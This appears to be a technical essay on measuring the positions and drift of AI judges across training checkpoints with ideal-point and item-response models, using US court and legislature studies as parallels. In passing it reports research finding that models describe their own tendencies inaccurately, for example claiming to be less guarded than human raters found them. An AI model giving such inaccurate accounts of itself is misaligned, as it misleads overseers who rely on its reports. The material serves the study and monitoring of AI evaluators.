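For a model that supports half of all proposals, a kappa of 0.77 means that about 11.5% of its answers have changed. A broad leaning is still visible at that rate, but an AI judge with the same instability would flip about 35 of 300 verdicts because of a verb, which could easily hide a small movement between checkpoints.

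These averages exclude the models that refused most often. Under the "as an LLM" wording, the researchers could compare answers on only 27% of the questions for Phi 4 and 4% for GLM 5 Turbo. Two Gemini models gave no comparable answers under any of the voter rewordings. Agreement under the "as an LLM" wording falls to 0.53 when refusals are counted as a third kind of answer and nearly all the models are included. Even rare refusals are a problem for scaling, because if a model declines the most contestable items, its position has to be estimated from the easy ones.

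Other evidence on stability is similar. *PoliticsBench* (2026) pressed models to take sides in four stages of role-play. The largest variation in a model's political score across the stages averaged 3.63 on a 20-point scale, which the study describes as relatively stable. Scores this stable are good enough to tell broad camps apart, but the variation is nearly a fifth of the scale.

### Before and after instruction tuning

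A base model has only been pretrained, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the survey to both versions of three models, five times with "Support" listed first and five times with "Oppose" listed first. They used each model's most common answer to each question to place it on the voter scale, where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.

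The base models were within a point of voters who favour neither party, except for Llama 3.1 70B, which was at −1.73 on the 2022 questions. The tuned versions were all close to the strong Democrats.

| Leftward shift from base to tuned | 2022 questions | 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The researchers conclude that the later training introduces the partisan leaning or greatly amplifies it. Three families are a small sample, but all six shifts are in the same direction, and other studies have also found that training changes models' values. The researchers also say that tuning makes the answers more coherent, because the variance fell, for example from 1.00 to 0.63 in Qwen. But by the formula above, the variance fell because the share of conservative answers moved away from one half, which is the same leftward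 shift measured another way.

A fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, answered every question with whichever option came first, "Support" or "Oppose". If the researchers had averaged its answers over the two orders instead of excluding it, it would have looked like a perfect centrist.

The other three base models gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time, so they were responding to something besides the order. But a base model may be placed near the middle partly because it has no settled position yet. This matters for a lineage that starts early in training, because the ideal-point model assumes the same spread of errors for every voter. A checkpoint whose answers have only become less random can therefore look like one that has moved away from the middle. Tracking is more reliable if it starts from the first checkpoint that gives the same verdicts when the options are swapped.

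### A position for each model and prompt

Aldahoul and colleagues use a model's "ideology" to mean only a fairly stable pattern of expressed positions, and they don't claim to have found what the model believes. They concede that a model has "a family of conditional response distributions", which depend on the role, instructions and other design choices, rather than one underlying ideology to estimate. Their estimates describe the model as a legislator, a justice or a voter.

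A human justice also votes in a role and might answer a survey differently at home, so justices and models differ in degree. Most people's views stay the same when a question is reworded, and they face pressure to be consistent from friends, parties and concern for their reputations. A model has no such pressures, so its consistency has to come from training.

For an AI judge, θ therefore describes a checkpoint together with a prompt. The prompt here means everything around the item, including the answer format. Debevc and colleagues found that making a model reason in free text before choosing an option systematically moved its coordinates, so a judge that writes a critique first may have a different position from the same checkpoint answering immediately. Chen and colleagues found that naming a party as the source of a motion changed the votes on identical text. GPT-4o mini, for example,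 became less supportive when the motion supposedly came from a right-wing party. A judge's choices may likewise change if it can see who wrote a reply.

The simplest way to handle prompt dependence is to treat each pair of checkpoint and prompt as a separate voter. Three checkpoints and four prompts then make twelve rows in the table of verdicts. If the checkpoints are the same distance apart under every prompt, researchers can say that the judge's position changed. Otherwise, they have to specify the prompt when they report a change.

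In Guo's peer-review experiment, Claude Opus's acceptance rate fell by 70 percentage points with the full standing instructions, but would have fallen by about 45 with the one-line version. A laboratory that uses the full instructions needs the first figure, though neither is the true change in the model.

Differences between prompt wordings can also be attributed to the instrument rather than the judge. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* does this by giving each wording its own discrimination and cut points. But if the wording changes what the judge approves, a laboratory that trains on the verdicts will care about the change either way.

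### The psychometric objection

Psychologists who build tests have a more basic objection, which is that a test may produce a score even when the thing tested lacks the trait being measured. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare giving a human test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the arm has no pulse.

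Comparing the trait scores of humans and models requires *measurement invariance*, which means that respondents with the same value of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. The answer to item i is modeled as αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ, where ξ is the trait, αᵢ is the item's intercept, and λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. This has the same form as the α + βθ + ε of the ideal-point model. If the intercepts or the λs differ between humans and models, equal scores don't mean equal traits. Similar averages prove little, because human averages on many personality scales lie near the midpoint, and if half the questions are reverse-scored, a model that gives the same answer to every question also scores at the midpoint.

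An item can work differently for people and language models. *Judge AI* (2026) had models decide a case that researchers had earlier given to US federal judges, and varied how sympathetic the defendant was and how strong the precedent was. Sympathy influenced the judges, but the models disregarded it, as law students had. A case that depends on sympathy could therefore distinguish between human judges while providing no information about a model's position.

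The second part of the objection is that what models say about themselves is a poor guide to what they do. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers, so that a mismatch couldn't be blamed on human personality traits not fitting models. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers formed five factors with excellent internal reliability (at least 0.93). Contreras then had 151 people and three AI judges rate the models' responses to ordinary requests.

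The people and the AI judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. The correlation was −0.14 for caution, the trait people rated most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

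People show this gap too. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that models and people declare with those they act on in everyday scenarios, and found a correlation of 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. The gap still rules out tracking an AI judge by asking each checkpoint how strict it is.

### Verdicts as behaviour

The natural answer is that an AI judge's verdicts are its behaviour, not a report about it. When a laboratory uses approvals as a training reward, it matters which replies the judge approves, whether or not the judge has anything like a belief. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of the whole field in *Large language model psychometrics*, where they define a model's traits as systematic patterns of response and make no claim about inner states. Contreras also recommends basing claims about a model on samples of rated behaviour.

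This reply resolves the gap between self-report and behaviour as long as the test resembles the model's actual use. The checkpoint has to be tested with the prompt it will have in use, the same kind of item and the same answer format. A role-played vote on a bill doesn't qualify, since models don't vote in Congress, and neither does a survey question about whether chatbots should discuss lock picks. A difference in format alone can make a comparison unreliable. Contreras also wrote items that described a scenario and offered four responses, and the models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on direct questions about the same tendencies (an average correlation of −0.07).

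A position estimated from verdicts also doesn't extend to what the model does when it isn't judging. A checkpoint could become stricter about other models' replies on lock picks and still explain lock picks itself. The evidence on how far positions carry over is mixed. Aldahoul and colleagues replayed 1,019 real political conversations through five models, and a panel of three AI judges found more liberal than conservative replies from each model. This matched the survey in general direction but not issue by issue. The judges agreed only modestly with one another, with a kappa of 0.38.

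The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,523 people, using models picked for their measured positions on particular issues. A three-minute conversation with one of these models did not detectably shift people's views towards the model's position unless the researchers had told the model to argue for that side.

Invariance is still a problem when tracking a lineage, but in a different form. The scale doesn't need to include humans, so it doesn't matter much if a case works differently for federal judges. But each item has to work the same way for every checkpoint, and Sühr and colleagues raise the problem of invariance between models as well. If a base checkpoint always picks the first option and its tuned descendant chooses based on the reply, the same item measures different things in each. Two checkpoints a few hundred steps apart in one stage of training are much safer to compare,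 but each item still has to be tested for invariance.

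## What verdicts alone cannot determine

Even if a checkpoint has a stable position and every item works the same way for every judge, verdicts alone leave some quantities undetermined. A quantity is *identified* if enough data would settle its value, and unidentified if several values would fit equally well no matter how many verdicts we collected. In an ideal-point model, the probability of a yes depends only on the sum α + βθ, so changing the positions and item parameters in a way that keeps every such sum the same doesn't affect how well the model fits the verdicts.

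### Origin, unit, direction and rotation

The lock-pick item had α = −0.4 and β = 1.2, and a checkpoint at θ = 0.5 approved it with probability Φ(0.2), or 0.58. Very different numbers give the same probability:

| | α | β | θ | α + βθ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Origin moved: 10 added to every position | −12.4 | 1.2 | 10.5 | 0.2 |
| Unit changed: every position doubled | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
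| Direction reversed | −0.4 | −1.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

Bafumi and colleagues note that an exam's answer key shows which end of the scale is better. A court has no answer key, so the analyst has to choose the scale's direction. Otherwise, a simulation that visits both the scale and its mirror image will average every position to zero. Bafumi and colleagues suggest requiring the very liberal William Douglas to lie to the left of the very conservative Antonin Scalia. A constraint on a centrist such as Sandra Day O'Connor would work badly, since she could fall on either side of zero. In a panel of AI judges, the constraint should likewise apply to the most permissive and strictest outside judges, not to a checkpoint in the middle.

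With two dimensions, each judge has two coordinates, each item has two discriminations, and the sum becomes α + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂. One axis might be permissiveness and the other concern for copyright. *Bayesian spatial voting model to characterize the legislative behavior* (Luque and Sosa, 2021) shows that rotating the positions and the discriminations by the same angle leaves the sum unchanged. An axis in the program's output can therefore be any mixture of permissiveness and concern for copyright.

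The number of constraints needed follows from the number of free choices. In d dimensions, we can multiply every position by a d × d matrix, which stretches, tilts and rotates the axes, and then add a list of d numbers, which moves the origin. The matrix has d² free numbers and the list has d, for a total of d(d + 1). There are two for d = 1, the unit and the origin, and six for d = 2.

Fixing the positions of d + 1 judges in d dimensions supplies the d(d + 1) constraints needed to determine the coordinate system. On a line, placing outside judge Q at −1 and P at 1 sets the origin, unit, and direction. On a plane, fixing three judges is enough if they don't lie on one line. Martin and Quinn instead used prior distributions to hold nine justices near chosen values in their first terms, such as −3 for Douglas and 2.5 for Scalia.

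Within a single period these choices are harmless. Any valid pair of fixed judges gives the same ordering and the same ratios between distances.

### Opposite histories that fit equally well

If every period brings entirely new cases, nothing ties the item parameters of one period to those of another. We can then pick any two numbers a and b for one period alone (a must not be zero) and make these replacements in it:

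θ becomes aθ + b, β becomes β/a, and α becomes α − βb/a.

The new sum is

(α − βb/a) + (β/a)(aθ + b) = α − βb/a + βθ + βb/a = α + βθ.

Every probability in that period stays the same, and the other periods do not change. Each period can have its own a and b.

Suppose a laboratory uses three AI judges, A, B and C, and retrains all of them between March and April. All the April replies are new. In March, the judges are at −1, 0 and 1. On a typical April reply, their approval probabilities are 0.16, 0.50 and 0.84. Here are three accounts of what happened:

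| | A | B | C | α of the reply | β of the reply | Cut point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges became more permissive | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| All judges became stricter | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| The judges moved apart | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

In each row, α + βθ equals −1, 0 and 1 for the three judges, so the probabilities are identical. In the first row, the judges became more lenient while the replies became riskier, and in the second, the judges became stricter while the replies became milder. We can rewrite the parameters of every other April reply in the same way, so adding more replies would not help us choose between the rows. Verdicts alone therefore cannot distinguish a shift shared by all the judges from a change in the replies.

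The verdicts do determine the judges' positions relative to one another. In March, B was halfway between A and C. If the April verdicts put B three quarters of the way from A to C, at least one judge must have moved relative to the others, though we can't tell which. With only two judges, we lose even this information, because a suitable a and b will turn any two positions into any other two in the same order. Suppose a laboratory compares its own judge with one commercial model. If the laboratory retrains its judge, the vendor updates the other, and both receive only new cases, the laboratory can learn nothing about drift unless the order of the two judges reverses.

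Rescaling estimated positions to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 is common in data analysis, and Bafumi and colleagues recommend it. This is sound for one set of data with one scale, but doing it separately for March and April would hide the problem by putting A, B and C at the same three positions in both months. The analyst would have unknowingly chosen a fourth history, in which no judge moved.

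### When every checkpoint gets the same items

Suppose the judges see one item in both periods, and its α and β stay the same. If we stretch the March scale by a₁ and the April scale by a₂, the item's new discrimination must equal both β/a₁ and β/a₂, so a₁ must equal a₂ unless β is zero. The same reasoning with α shows that the shifts b₁ and b₂ must also be equal. Only one stretch and one shift remain undetermined for the whole lineage, and two constraints fix them. In principle, one shared item is enough to link the two scales, but with noisy verdicts we need many.

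Fixing Q at −1 and P at 1 makes movement between checkpoints interpretable. Suppose three successive checkpoints have θ values of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4. The judge became stricter twice, and the second move was one and a half times as long as the first. That ratio would be the same if Q and P were fixed at other values. The zero point is still arbitrary, so a negative θ doesn't mean a judge is strict in any absolute sense.

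All of this assumes that the item parameters stay fixed. If a checkpoint's probability of approving the lock-pick reply rises from 0.58 to 0.92, its position may have moved from 0.5 to 1.5. But the position may have stayed at 0.5 while the item's α rose from −0.4 to 0.8, for instance because someone rewrote the judging prompt. If every item's α rises by the same multiple of its β, the effect on the verdicts is identical to that of a change in position. Repeating items therefore replaces the assumption that new cases resemble the old ones on average with the assumption that each item keeps working in the same way, which is easier to check. Frozen outside judges can also put the periods on a common scale, if their positions stay fixed.

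### The dispute over drifting justices

Political scientists have argued over this problem with the US Supreme Court. In *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices*, Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2007) used Martin-Quinn scores, the term-by-term ideal points from Martin and Quinn's dynamic model. They found that 22 of the 26 justices who had served at least ten terms since 1937 had drifted, twelve to the left, seven to the right and three in more complicated ways.

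The Court almost never hears the same case twice, so comparing scores across terms requires other links. One is justices whose service overlapped with both earlier and later colleagues. Earl Warren never sat with Scalia, for example, but both sat with William Brennan. The other links are assumptions, which Epstein and colleagues explain in a footnote: positions change only smoothly, the parameters behind the cut points come from a common distribution, and votes consistent with the whole Court moving together count as a change in the cut points.

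These assumptions have opposing effects, because a lasting shift in every cut point is unlikely if the cut points in all terms come from one distribution. The votes provide no information about how to divide a shared movement between justices and cases, so the division depends on the model's prior distributions.

In reply, Farnsworth (2007) particularly criticized the claim about drift in *The Use and Limits of Martin-Quinn Scores to Assess Supreme Court Justices*. The reviewer in SCOTUSblog's *Academic Round-Up* thought that justices obviously drift and did not object to the scores in general, but doubted that the scores could measure the drift.

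Harry Blackmun, one of the clearest leftward movers in the data, maintained that the Court had moved and he had not. John Paul Stevens told reporters much the same, but the National Journal column *How Republican Justices Evolve Leftward*, which reports his remark, says he was fooling himself.

The ambiguity matters most for claims about what would have happened at another time. In 2003, the Court upheld a law school's affirmative action programme in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, with O'Connor in the majority. Epstein and colleagues calculate that the same outcome would have had a probability of only 0.32 in the 1994 term. Their calculation compares a cut point estimated from 2003 votes with positions estimated from 1994 votes, so an error in aligning the two scales would change the result.

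*How Not to Lie with Judicial Votes* (Ho and Quinn, 2010) includes this kind of extrapolation across time among the problems with how people use the scores. It also warns against cardinal interpretation, which treats the difference between two scores as a measured distance. Quinn co-invented the scores and worked on the 2007 study.

Ho and Quinn offer a more modest defence of the scores, arguing that a measurement model can be useful even to readers who doubt the spatial theory behind it, because it summarises differences in how justices vote. On their website, Martin and Quinn likewise describe the scores as measures of "relative location". On this reading, "Blackmun drifted" means that he moved relative to his colleagues, which the votes can establish. He started well to the right of centre and retired well to the left of it. For Blackmun to have stood still, colleagues on both sides of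 him would have had to move right together.

Evidence from outside the scaling also counts against that story. Blackmun dissented in 1972 when the Court struck down the existing death penalty laws, but in 1994 he wrote that he would no longer take part in administering the death penalty. These two cases are about as close as a court comes to giving a judge the same item twice.

The finding that many justices moved relative to one another is therefore fairly secure. The count of twelve moving left and seven moving right is much less secure, because adding a small amount to every position each term would turn some of the leftward movers into rightward ones. Letting positions change also improved the fit of Martin and Quinn's model only slightly, from 74% of votes classified correctly to 76%.

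Even an undisputed movement might not be ideological. *What Is Judicial Ideology, and How Should We Measure It?* points out that the same judicial behaviour can have ideological and non-ideological explanations.

A laboratory doesn't have to extrapolate from scores across time, because it can put a June reply to its January checkpoint.

### Judges that are too consistent

Repeating items doesn't help if the verdicts contain too little noise. The ideal-point model takes its unit from the random error, whose variance it fixes at 1. Human justices vote unpredictably enough for this to work. A language model at temperature zero gives nearly the same answers every time, and a small panel of such judges may sort the items perfectly, which leaves too little error to set the unit.

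The earlier table of verdicts, without checkpoint 3, is an example. Only the lock-pick item separates the two remaining checkpoints: the first approves and the second rejects. If their positions are 0.5 and −0.5 and the cut point is 0, each of these two verdicts has a probability of Φ(1), or 0.84, when β is 2, and Φ(3), or 0.999, when β is 6. Every increase in β improves the fit, so no finite value is best, a situation statisticians call *perfect separation*.

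The positions become just as arbitrary. We could put checkpoint 1 at 0.01 or at 5, and a steep enough item would fit its verdict equally well. The table shows the order of the judges and cut points but not the distances between them, so we know that the judge became stricter between the two checkpoints, but not by how much.

When a panel has perfect separation, a Bayesian program still reports a distance between checkpoints, because its prior makes enormous values of β improbable. Martin and Quinn's prior for β has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which puts 95% of values between about −2 and 2. In such a panel, this prior would largely determine the distance. One can test this by doubling the prior's standard deviation and fitting the model again. If the distances change much, only the order of the checkpoints is worth reporting.

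A single judge can also lie outside the range that the items can measure. In Martin and Quinn's model with fixed positions, Douglas is at −6.66 and the next most liberal justice, Thurgood Marshall, is at −2.02. The standard deviation of Douglas's estimate is 0.61, compared with 0.04 for the centrist Byron White. Bafumi and colleagues suggest that his position is hard to estimate because nobody sat to his left to anchor it. A checkpoint that rejects nearly everything after safety training is similarly hard to place, and its θ could be −3 or −30. Estimating θ requires some items so innocuous that even this checkpoint approves them.

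Asking every question ten times doesn't solve the problem. At temperature zero, this mostly produces ten copies of each verdict. The ideal-point model treats them as independent observations, so the error bars shrink even though the copies add little information. A higher temperature adds real variation, but the unit of the scale then depends on the temperature, so the temperature has to be the same for every checkpoint.

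### Panels too small to pin down the items

*Small chamber ideal point estimation* (2009) addresses a related weakness. Most estimators work well with many voters and many bills, but for small bodies such as courts they are subject to the *incidental parameters problem*. Each new item adds parameters that only the panel's few members provide information about. Adding items therefore never makes the item parameter estimates more precise, and their errors distort the estimated positions.

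The distortion appears even with two judges under the Rasch model, in which all items have the same discrimination. Suppose judge A is more permissive than judge B by a distance δ. Items on which they agree provide no information about δ. When they disagree, the probability that A is the one who approves is 1/(1 + exp(−δ)), which is 73% if δ is 1.

Maximum likelihood also estimates an α for each of these items, and the estimate always puts the cut point midway between the two judges. Each judge is then δ/2 from the cut point, so the fitted probability that A approves is 1/(1 + exp(−δ/2)). To match the observed 73%, the estimate of δ has to be 2, twice the true value, and it would still be 2 with 300,000 items.

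The exaggeration shrinks as the panel grows. In this simple model, the factor is roughly J/(J − 1) for J judges, or about 1.25 for five judges and 1.03 for thirty. A constant factor would cancel out of comparisons between checkpoints. But if a laboratory adds outside judges halfway through a project and fits each half separately, the later checkpoints will seem closer together than the earlier ones.

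The 2009 paper proposes an estimator that avoids the problem, and in simulations it outperformed conventional estimators for small chambers. A standard remedy is to treat the item parameters as random draws from a common distribution and average over them, as test theorists often do with test-takers' abilities. The estimates then depend on that distribution being right. If the replies come from a model that is still being trained, their cut points may shift from month to month, and assuming a fixed distribution would make it look as if the judges had moved.

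Counting checkpoints as independent judges overstates the size of a panel. *Valence and interactions in judicial voting* criticises many statistical studies of courts for assuming that decisions are independent. Its model allows justices to influence one another. Fitted to Supreme Court votes from 1946 to 2021, the model gave strong evidence of such influence, and its estimates of the justices' leanings differed from widely cited ideology scores.

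Checkpoints don't influence one another in this way, but their inherited quirks have a similar effect. In the extreme case, twenty identical checkpoints are scaled with P and Q, so each item receives 22 verdicts from only three distinct judges. When the twenty copies approve an item and Q rejects it, the model counts a single piece of evidence that the item separates them twenty times, and it overestimates β. Ten outside judges from different developers would therefore improve the item estimates more than another hundred checkpoints from the same run.

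## Tying the scales of different checkpoints together

To compare positions from two periods, we need a judge or a case that stays the same in both. A *bridge judge* is a judge we assume holds the same position on two scales. An *anchor item* is an item that every checkpoint receives unchanged and whose α and β we assume stay the same.

Without such a link, a position depends on who else is on the scale. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) gives an example from testing in which one examinee's estimate moved by 69% of the scores' spread when only the surrounding population changed. A checkpoint's θ would move similarly if a laboratory added several lenient judges to its panel and then reset the average to zero.

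### Judges that stay put

Legislators in California and Pennsylvania don't vote on the same bills, but some of them later win seats in Congress. Shor, Berry and McCarty (2007), in *A Bridge to Somewhere*, assume that these politicians keep their positions when they move. They found 14 of these politicians for California, nine for Florida, and eight each for Pennsylvania and Michigan. None had served in two state legislatures, but linking each state to Congress also links the states to one another.

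They used two methods. *Pooled scaling* puts all the votes into one table, with gaps where a legislator never had the chance to vote on a bill, and estimates everything at once. *Linear mapping* scales each institution separately, then uses a regression to find the stretch and shift that best convert the bridges' positions from one scale to the other.

A linear mapping can use the frozen outside judges P and Q to place June positions on the January scale. Suppose Q is at −1 and P at 1 in January. In June, a separate fit to new items puts Q at −0.4, P at 1.2 and the current checkpoint at 0.2. Multiplying the June positions by 1.25 and subtracting 0.5 returns Q to −1 and P to 1, and puts the checkpoint at −0.25.

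With only two bridges, an error in either one directly affects the result. If an unannounced update had moved Q's true June position to −1.4, the checkpoint's true position would be −0.5. A regression over a dozen bridges would reduce the effect of such an error.

A politician who enters Congress has new constituents and new party leaders, so it is debatable whether their position stays constant. A frozen AI judge is a better bridge, as long as its prompt, software and temperature also stay the same. An open model run on the laboratory's own machines meets these conditions more reliably than a commercial model that its vendor can change.

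A frozen judge used as a bridge between checkpoints can still have different positions on different kinds of items. Lipman, Moser and Rodriguez (2023), in *Explaining Differences in Voting Patterns Across Voting Domains Using Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, compared procedural votes with votes on final passage in the US House over 42 years. Members who belonged to the minority party or had moderate constituencies were more likely to have different ideal points on the two kinds of vote. A frozen judge may similarly be permissive about lock picks and strict about medical doses. If the January items are mostly about locks and the June items are mostly about medicine, its position changes even though its weights don't. Bridge judges therefore work best when the mix of subjects stays the same.

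### Cases that stay put

The alternative is to find cases on which people from different periods or institutions have all taken a position. Bailey (2007), in *Comparable Preference Estimates across Time and Institutions*, used such cases to put presidents, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices on one scale. The later data release, Bailey (2021), in *Bridge Ideal Points*, covers 1950 to 2020 and includes these links:

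- 42,415 positions that members of Congress took on Supreme Court cases, in legal briefs, public statements, roll-call votes and tweets;
- 1,320 positions that presidents took on votes in Congress, and 681 that they took on Supreme Court cases;
- 2,380 positions that justices took on earlier cases in their written opinions;
- 277 votes in Congress and 360 Court cases that Bailey could rank as more or less conservative than another vote or case.

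The rankings are an unusual link because nobody has to answer both items. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 extended the act of 1964, so the 1991 act's cut point must lie further to the left. An experimenter can build similar pairs for an AI judge. If one reply explains how lock picks work and a second adds instructions for using them, the second should have the more permissive cut point.

These links change estimates of the Court's ideological history. Martin and Quinn's scores, which use a common distribution of cut points, show the Court moving sharply right in the early 1970s and reaching a conservative peak at about the time it legalised abortion and struck down the death penalty. Bailey's estimates also show a move to the right, but they place the Court in fairly liberal territory, with a quite liberal caseload. Positions on shared cases can distinguish between these two accounts, which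 votes within the Court could not do.

The weakness is that people choose when to speak. Presidents don't comment on a random sample of cases, and a justice who criticises an old decision already knows its consequences.

*Anchors Away* (Asmussen and Jo, 2017) uses identical bills instead. Asmussen and Jo object to methods that fix legislators' positions or limit their movement, because some theories predict that legislators respond to elections and to changes in their constituencies. For the Congresses from 1991 to 2011, they match votes on a bill in one chamber or session with votes or cosponsorship decisions on the same bill in another. These shared bills fix the scale, so the method doesn't have to limit how far legislators can move.

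This approach assumes that items with identical text are identical. But in the spatial model, the cut point lies halfway between the yes and no outcomes, and a bill's text determines only the yes outcome. Suppose a bill would raise the minimum wage to $10. If the current wage is $7, the cut point is $8.50, but if the wage later rises to $9, the same bill's cut point is $9.50. For an AI judge, the no outcome depends on what the prompt says about rejected replies. Sending them back for revision is milder than discarding them, so changing that instruction could move every cut point without changing any item's text.

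### Estimating which judges moved

The researcher may not know in advance which legislators kept the same positions. Lipman and colleagues call choosing the bridges beforehand a very strong assumption, and point out that natural candidates, such as party leaders, may be the legislators whose changes are most interesting.

*Assessing differences in legislators' revealed preferences* (Lofland, Rodríguez and Moser, 2016) estimates from the votes which legislators are bridges. Each legislator has a hidden indicator, which is 1 if their positions in the two periods are equal and 0 if they can differ. The model estimates the probability that each indicator is 1 together with its other parameters. In d dimensions, it needs d + 1 fixed positions to set the first scale and at least d + 1 bridges to tie the second scale to it, so its prior rules out any smaller number of bridges.

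The researchers studied the US Senate of 2001 and 2002. Each party held 50 seats, and the Republicans had control until May 2001, when Senator Jim Jeffords left the party and gave the Democrats control. The researchers compared 166 votes from before his announcement with 467 from after it.

Lofland and colleagues found evidence that 14 of the 100 senators changed position. The probability of a change was above 0.99 for seven of them, including Jeffords, the Democratic leader Tom Daschle and John McCain. It was between 0.8 and 0.9 for five others and between 0.65 and 0.75 for the last two. If a party takes more extreme positions when it is in the minority, as one theory predicts, senators of both parties should have moved to the right after the switch, but nine of the 14 moved left. Lofland and colleagues conclude, based on Jeffords alone, that changing party may affect a senator's position,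 and they find no evidence that majority status does.

The list depends slightly on the shape of the curve. Replacing Φ with a logistic curve, which gives unexpected votes less weight, removes the evidence of change for two senators, including the Republican leader Trent Lott. Senate leaders sometimes vote against their own side for procedural reasons, so a few such votes may have produced Lott's apparent change.

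Clinton and colleagues had earlier scaled the two periods separately, standardised each set of positions, and looked for changes in senators' ranks. Lofland and colleagues compared their model with this method on simulated data in which 12 senators had moved. On a measure of how well each method separates movers from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their model scored 0.98 and the rank comparison 0.86. When no senators had moved, the model produced almost no false alarms at any threshold above 0.5.

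However, the method favours scales on which many voters' positions stay the same. If eight of ten AI judges on a panel become stricter by exactly the same amount, the model will probably treat those eight as the bridges and estimate that the two unchanged judges became more permissive. Stretching and shifting a one-dimensional scale can always align two apparent bridges, so they provide evidence only when there are at least three. A laboratory can avoid much of this problem by specifying in the model which judges are frozen, and estimating bridge indicators only for commercial judges whose updates it can't see.

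### The same items for every checkpoint

A laboratory can give the same 200 replies to this week's checkpoint and to one from last year, so it doesn't need to search for cases that happen to recur. No judge's position has to stay fixed, and the two checkpoints can be any distance apart. This makes anchor items the natural way to link checkpoints within a lineage.

Linking checkpoints through anchors implicitly assumes that the anchors' parameters stay fixed. If every α shifts in proportion to its β, the effect on the verdicts is exactly the same as a move in θ. Verdicts on the anchors therefore can't show whether the whole set has shifted, only whether some anchors imply a different move by the judge than the rest do.

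An item shows *differential item functioning* when two judges who hold the same position have different probabilities of approving it. Let δ be the extra amount that an item's intercept gains between checkpoint 1 and checkpoint 2. If p₁ and p₂ are the two approval probabilities, the move that this item implies is

[Φ⁻¹(p₂) − Φ⁻¹(p₁)] / β = (θ₂ − θ₁) + δ/β,

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a value of α + βθ. If δ/β is the same for every item, it merges with the change in θ. If it is large for only a few items, those items stand out. (The discrimination can change too, in which case the size of the disagreement depends on the judge's position.)

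Suppose there are ten anchors, all with β = 1. Each checkpoint answers each anchor 400 times, at the same temperature above zero, which gives approval rates instead of single verdicts. On the first anchor, the rate falls from 69% to 46%. The corresponding values of α + βθ are 0.5 and −0.1, so the implied move is −0.6. The ten results are:

| Anchor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
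| Implied move | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Seven of the ten anchors imply that the judge moved by about −0.5, and the other three imply a move in the opposite direction. These nearly cancel out, so the average of −0.05 makes it look as if the judge hardly moved.

Test theorists deal with this by *purification*, which means removing the anchors that disagree and estimating the link again. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, do this for the Duolingo English Test. They fit a provisional link, drop the tenth of the anchors that fit it worst, and refit, for at most five rounds. Applied to the ten anchors above, with the average move as the link, the procedure runs as follows:

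| Round | Anchors left | Average move | Largest misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −0.05 | 1.25 (anchor 10) |
| 2 | 9 | −0.19 | 1.19 (anchor 9) |
| 3 | 8 | −0.34 | 1.14 (anchor 8) |
| 4 | 7 | −0.50 | 0.10 |

With 400 answers per checkpoint, the standard error of one anchor's implied move is about 0.09. The misfits left in round 4 are no larger than this noise, so a fifth round would only remove a sound anchor.

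After purification, Jewsbury and colleagues fit the final link with a method that limits the influence of any anchor that still differs from the rest. Taking the median is a simpler way to do this, and here it gives −0.45 without removing any anchors. They argue that individual anchors can vary as long as the set is invariant in aggregate. On four quarters of test data, their linked estimates of item location correlated at 0.998 with those from a single fit to all the data. The links therefore reproduce the single fit, but that fit also assumes that items keep their parameters.

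Purification keeps the largest group of anchors that agree, which isn't necessarily the group that stayed the same. If six of the ten had gained an extra 1.5, it would have discarded the four that hadn't. Choosing between the groups requires reading the items and knowing what happened in training. If anchors 8 to 10 all involve copyright, the judge probably became stricter in general and more lenient about copyright. A laboratory that deleted those three anchors without reporting it would leave the copyright change out of its findings.

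This kind of check needs repeated answers that vary. At temperature zero, each anchor yields only one yes or no, which is far too little to assess it. The laboratory can instead compare groups of replies, such as 50 that involve copyright and 50 that don't, to see whether both groups imply the same move between checkpoints.

### How many anchors, and which ones

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measures how many fixed, human-labelled cases a monitor needs as anchors. Each time the judge rescores an anchor, the monitor compares the gap between the new score and the human rating with the average gap at the start. Li tested this by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash a quarter of the way through streams of 1,200 cases. The switch raised average scores by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1.

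| Anchor set | Rescorings after the change | Detected, chatbot replies | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 anchors, one every 20 cases | about 45 | 7% | 7% |
| 150 anchors, one every 8 cases | about 112 | 62% | 38% |
| 200 anchors, one every 5 cases | about 180 | 100% | 83% |

The number of anchors and the frequency of rescoring rose together, so these results don't show which mattered more. Too few rescorings can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. When Li simulated a harsher judge, with scores 0.25 lower, the smallest design signaled a change in the chatbot instead of the judge in 48 of 60 runs, because the falling scores on ordinary cases triggered the chatbot alarm before the judge alarm.

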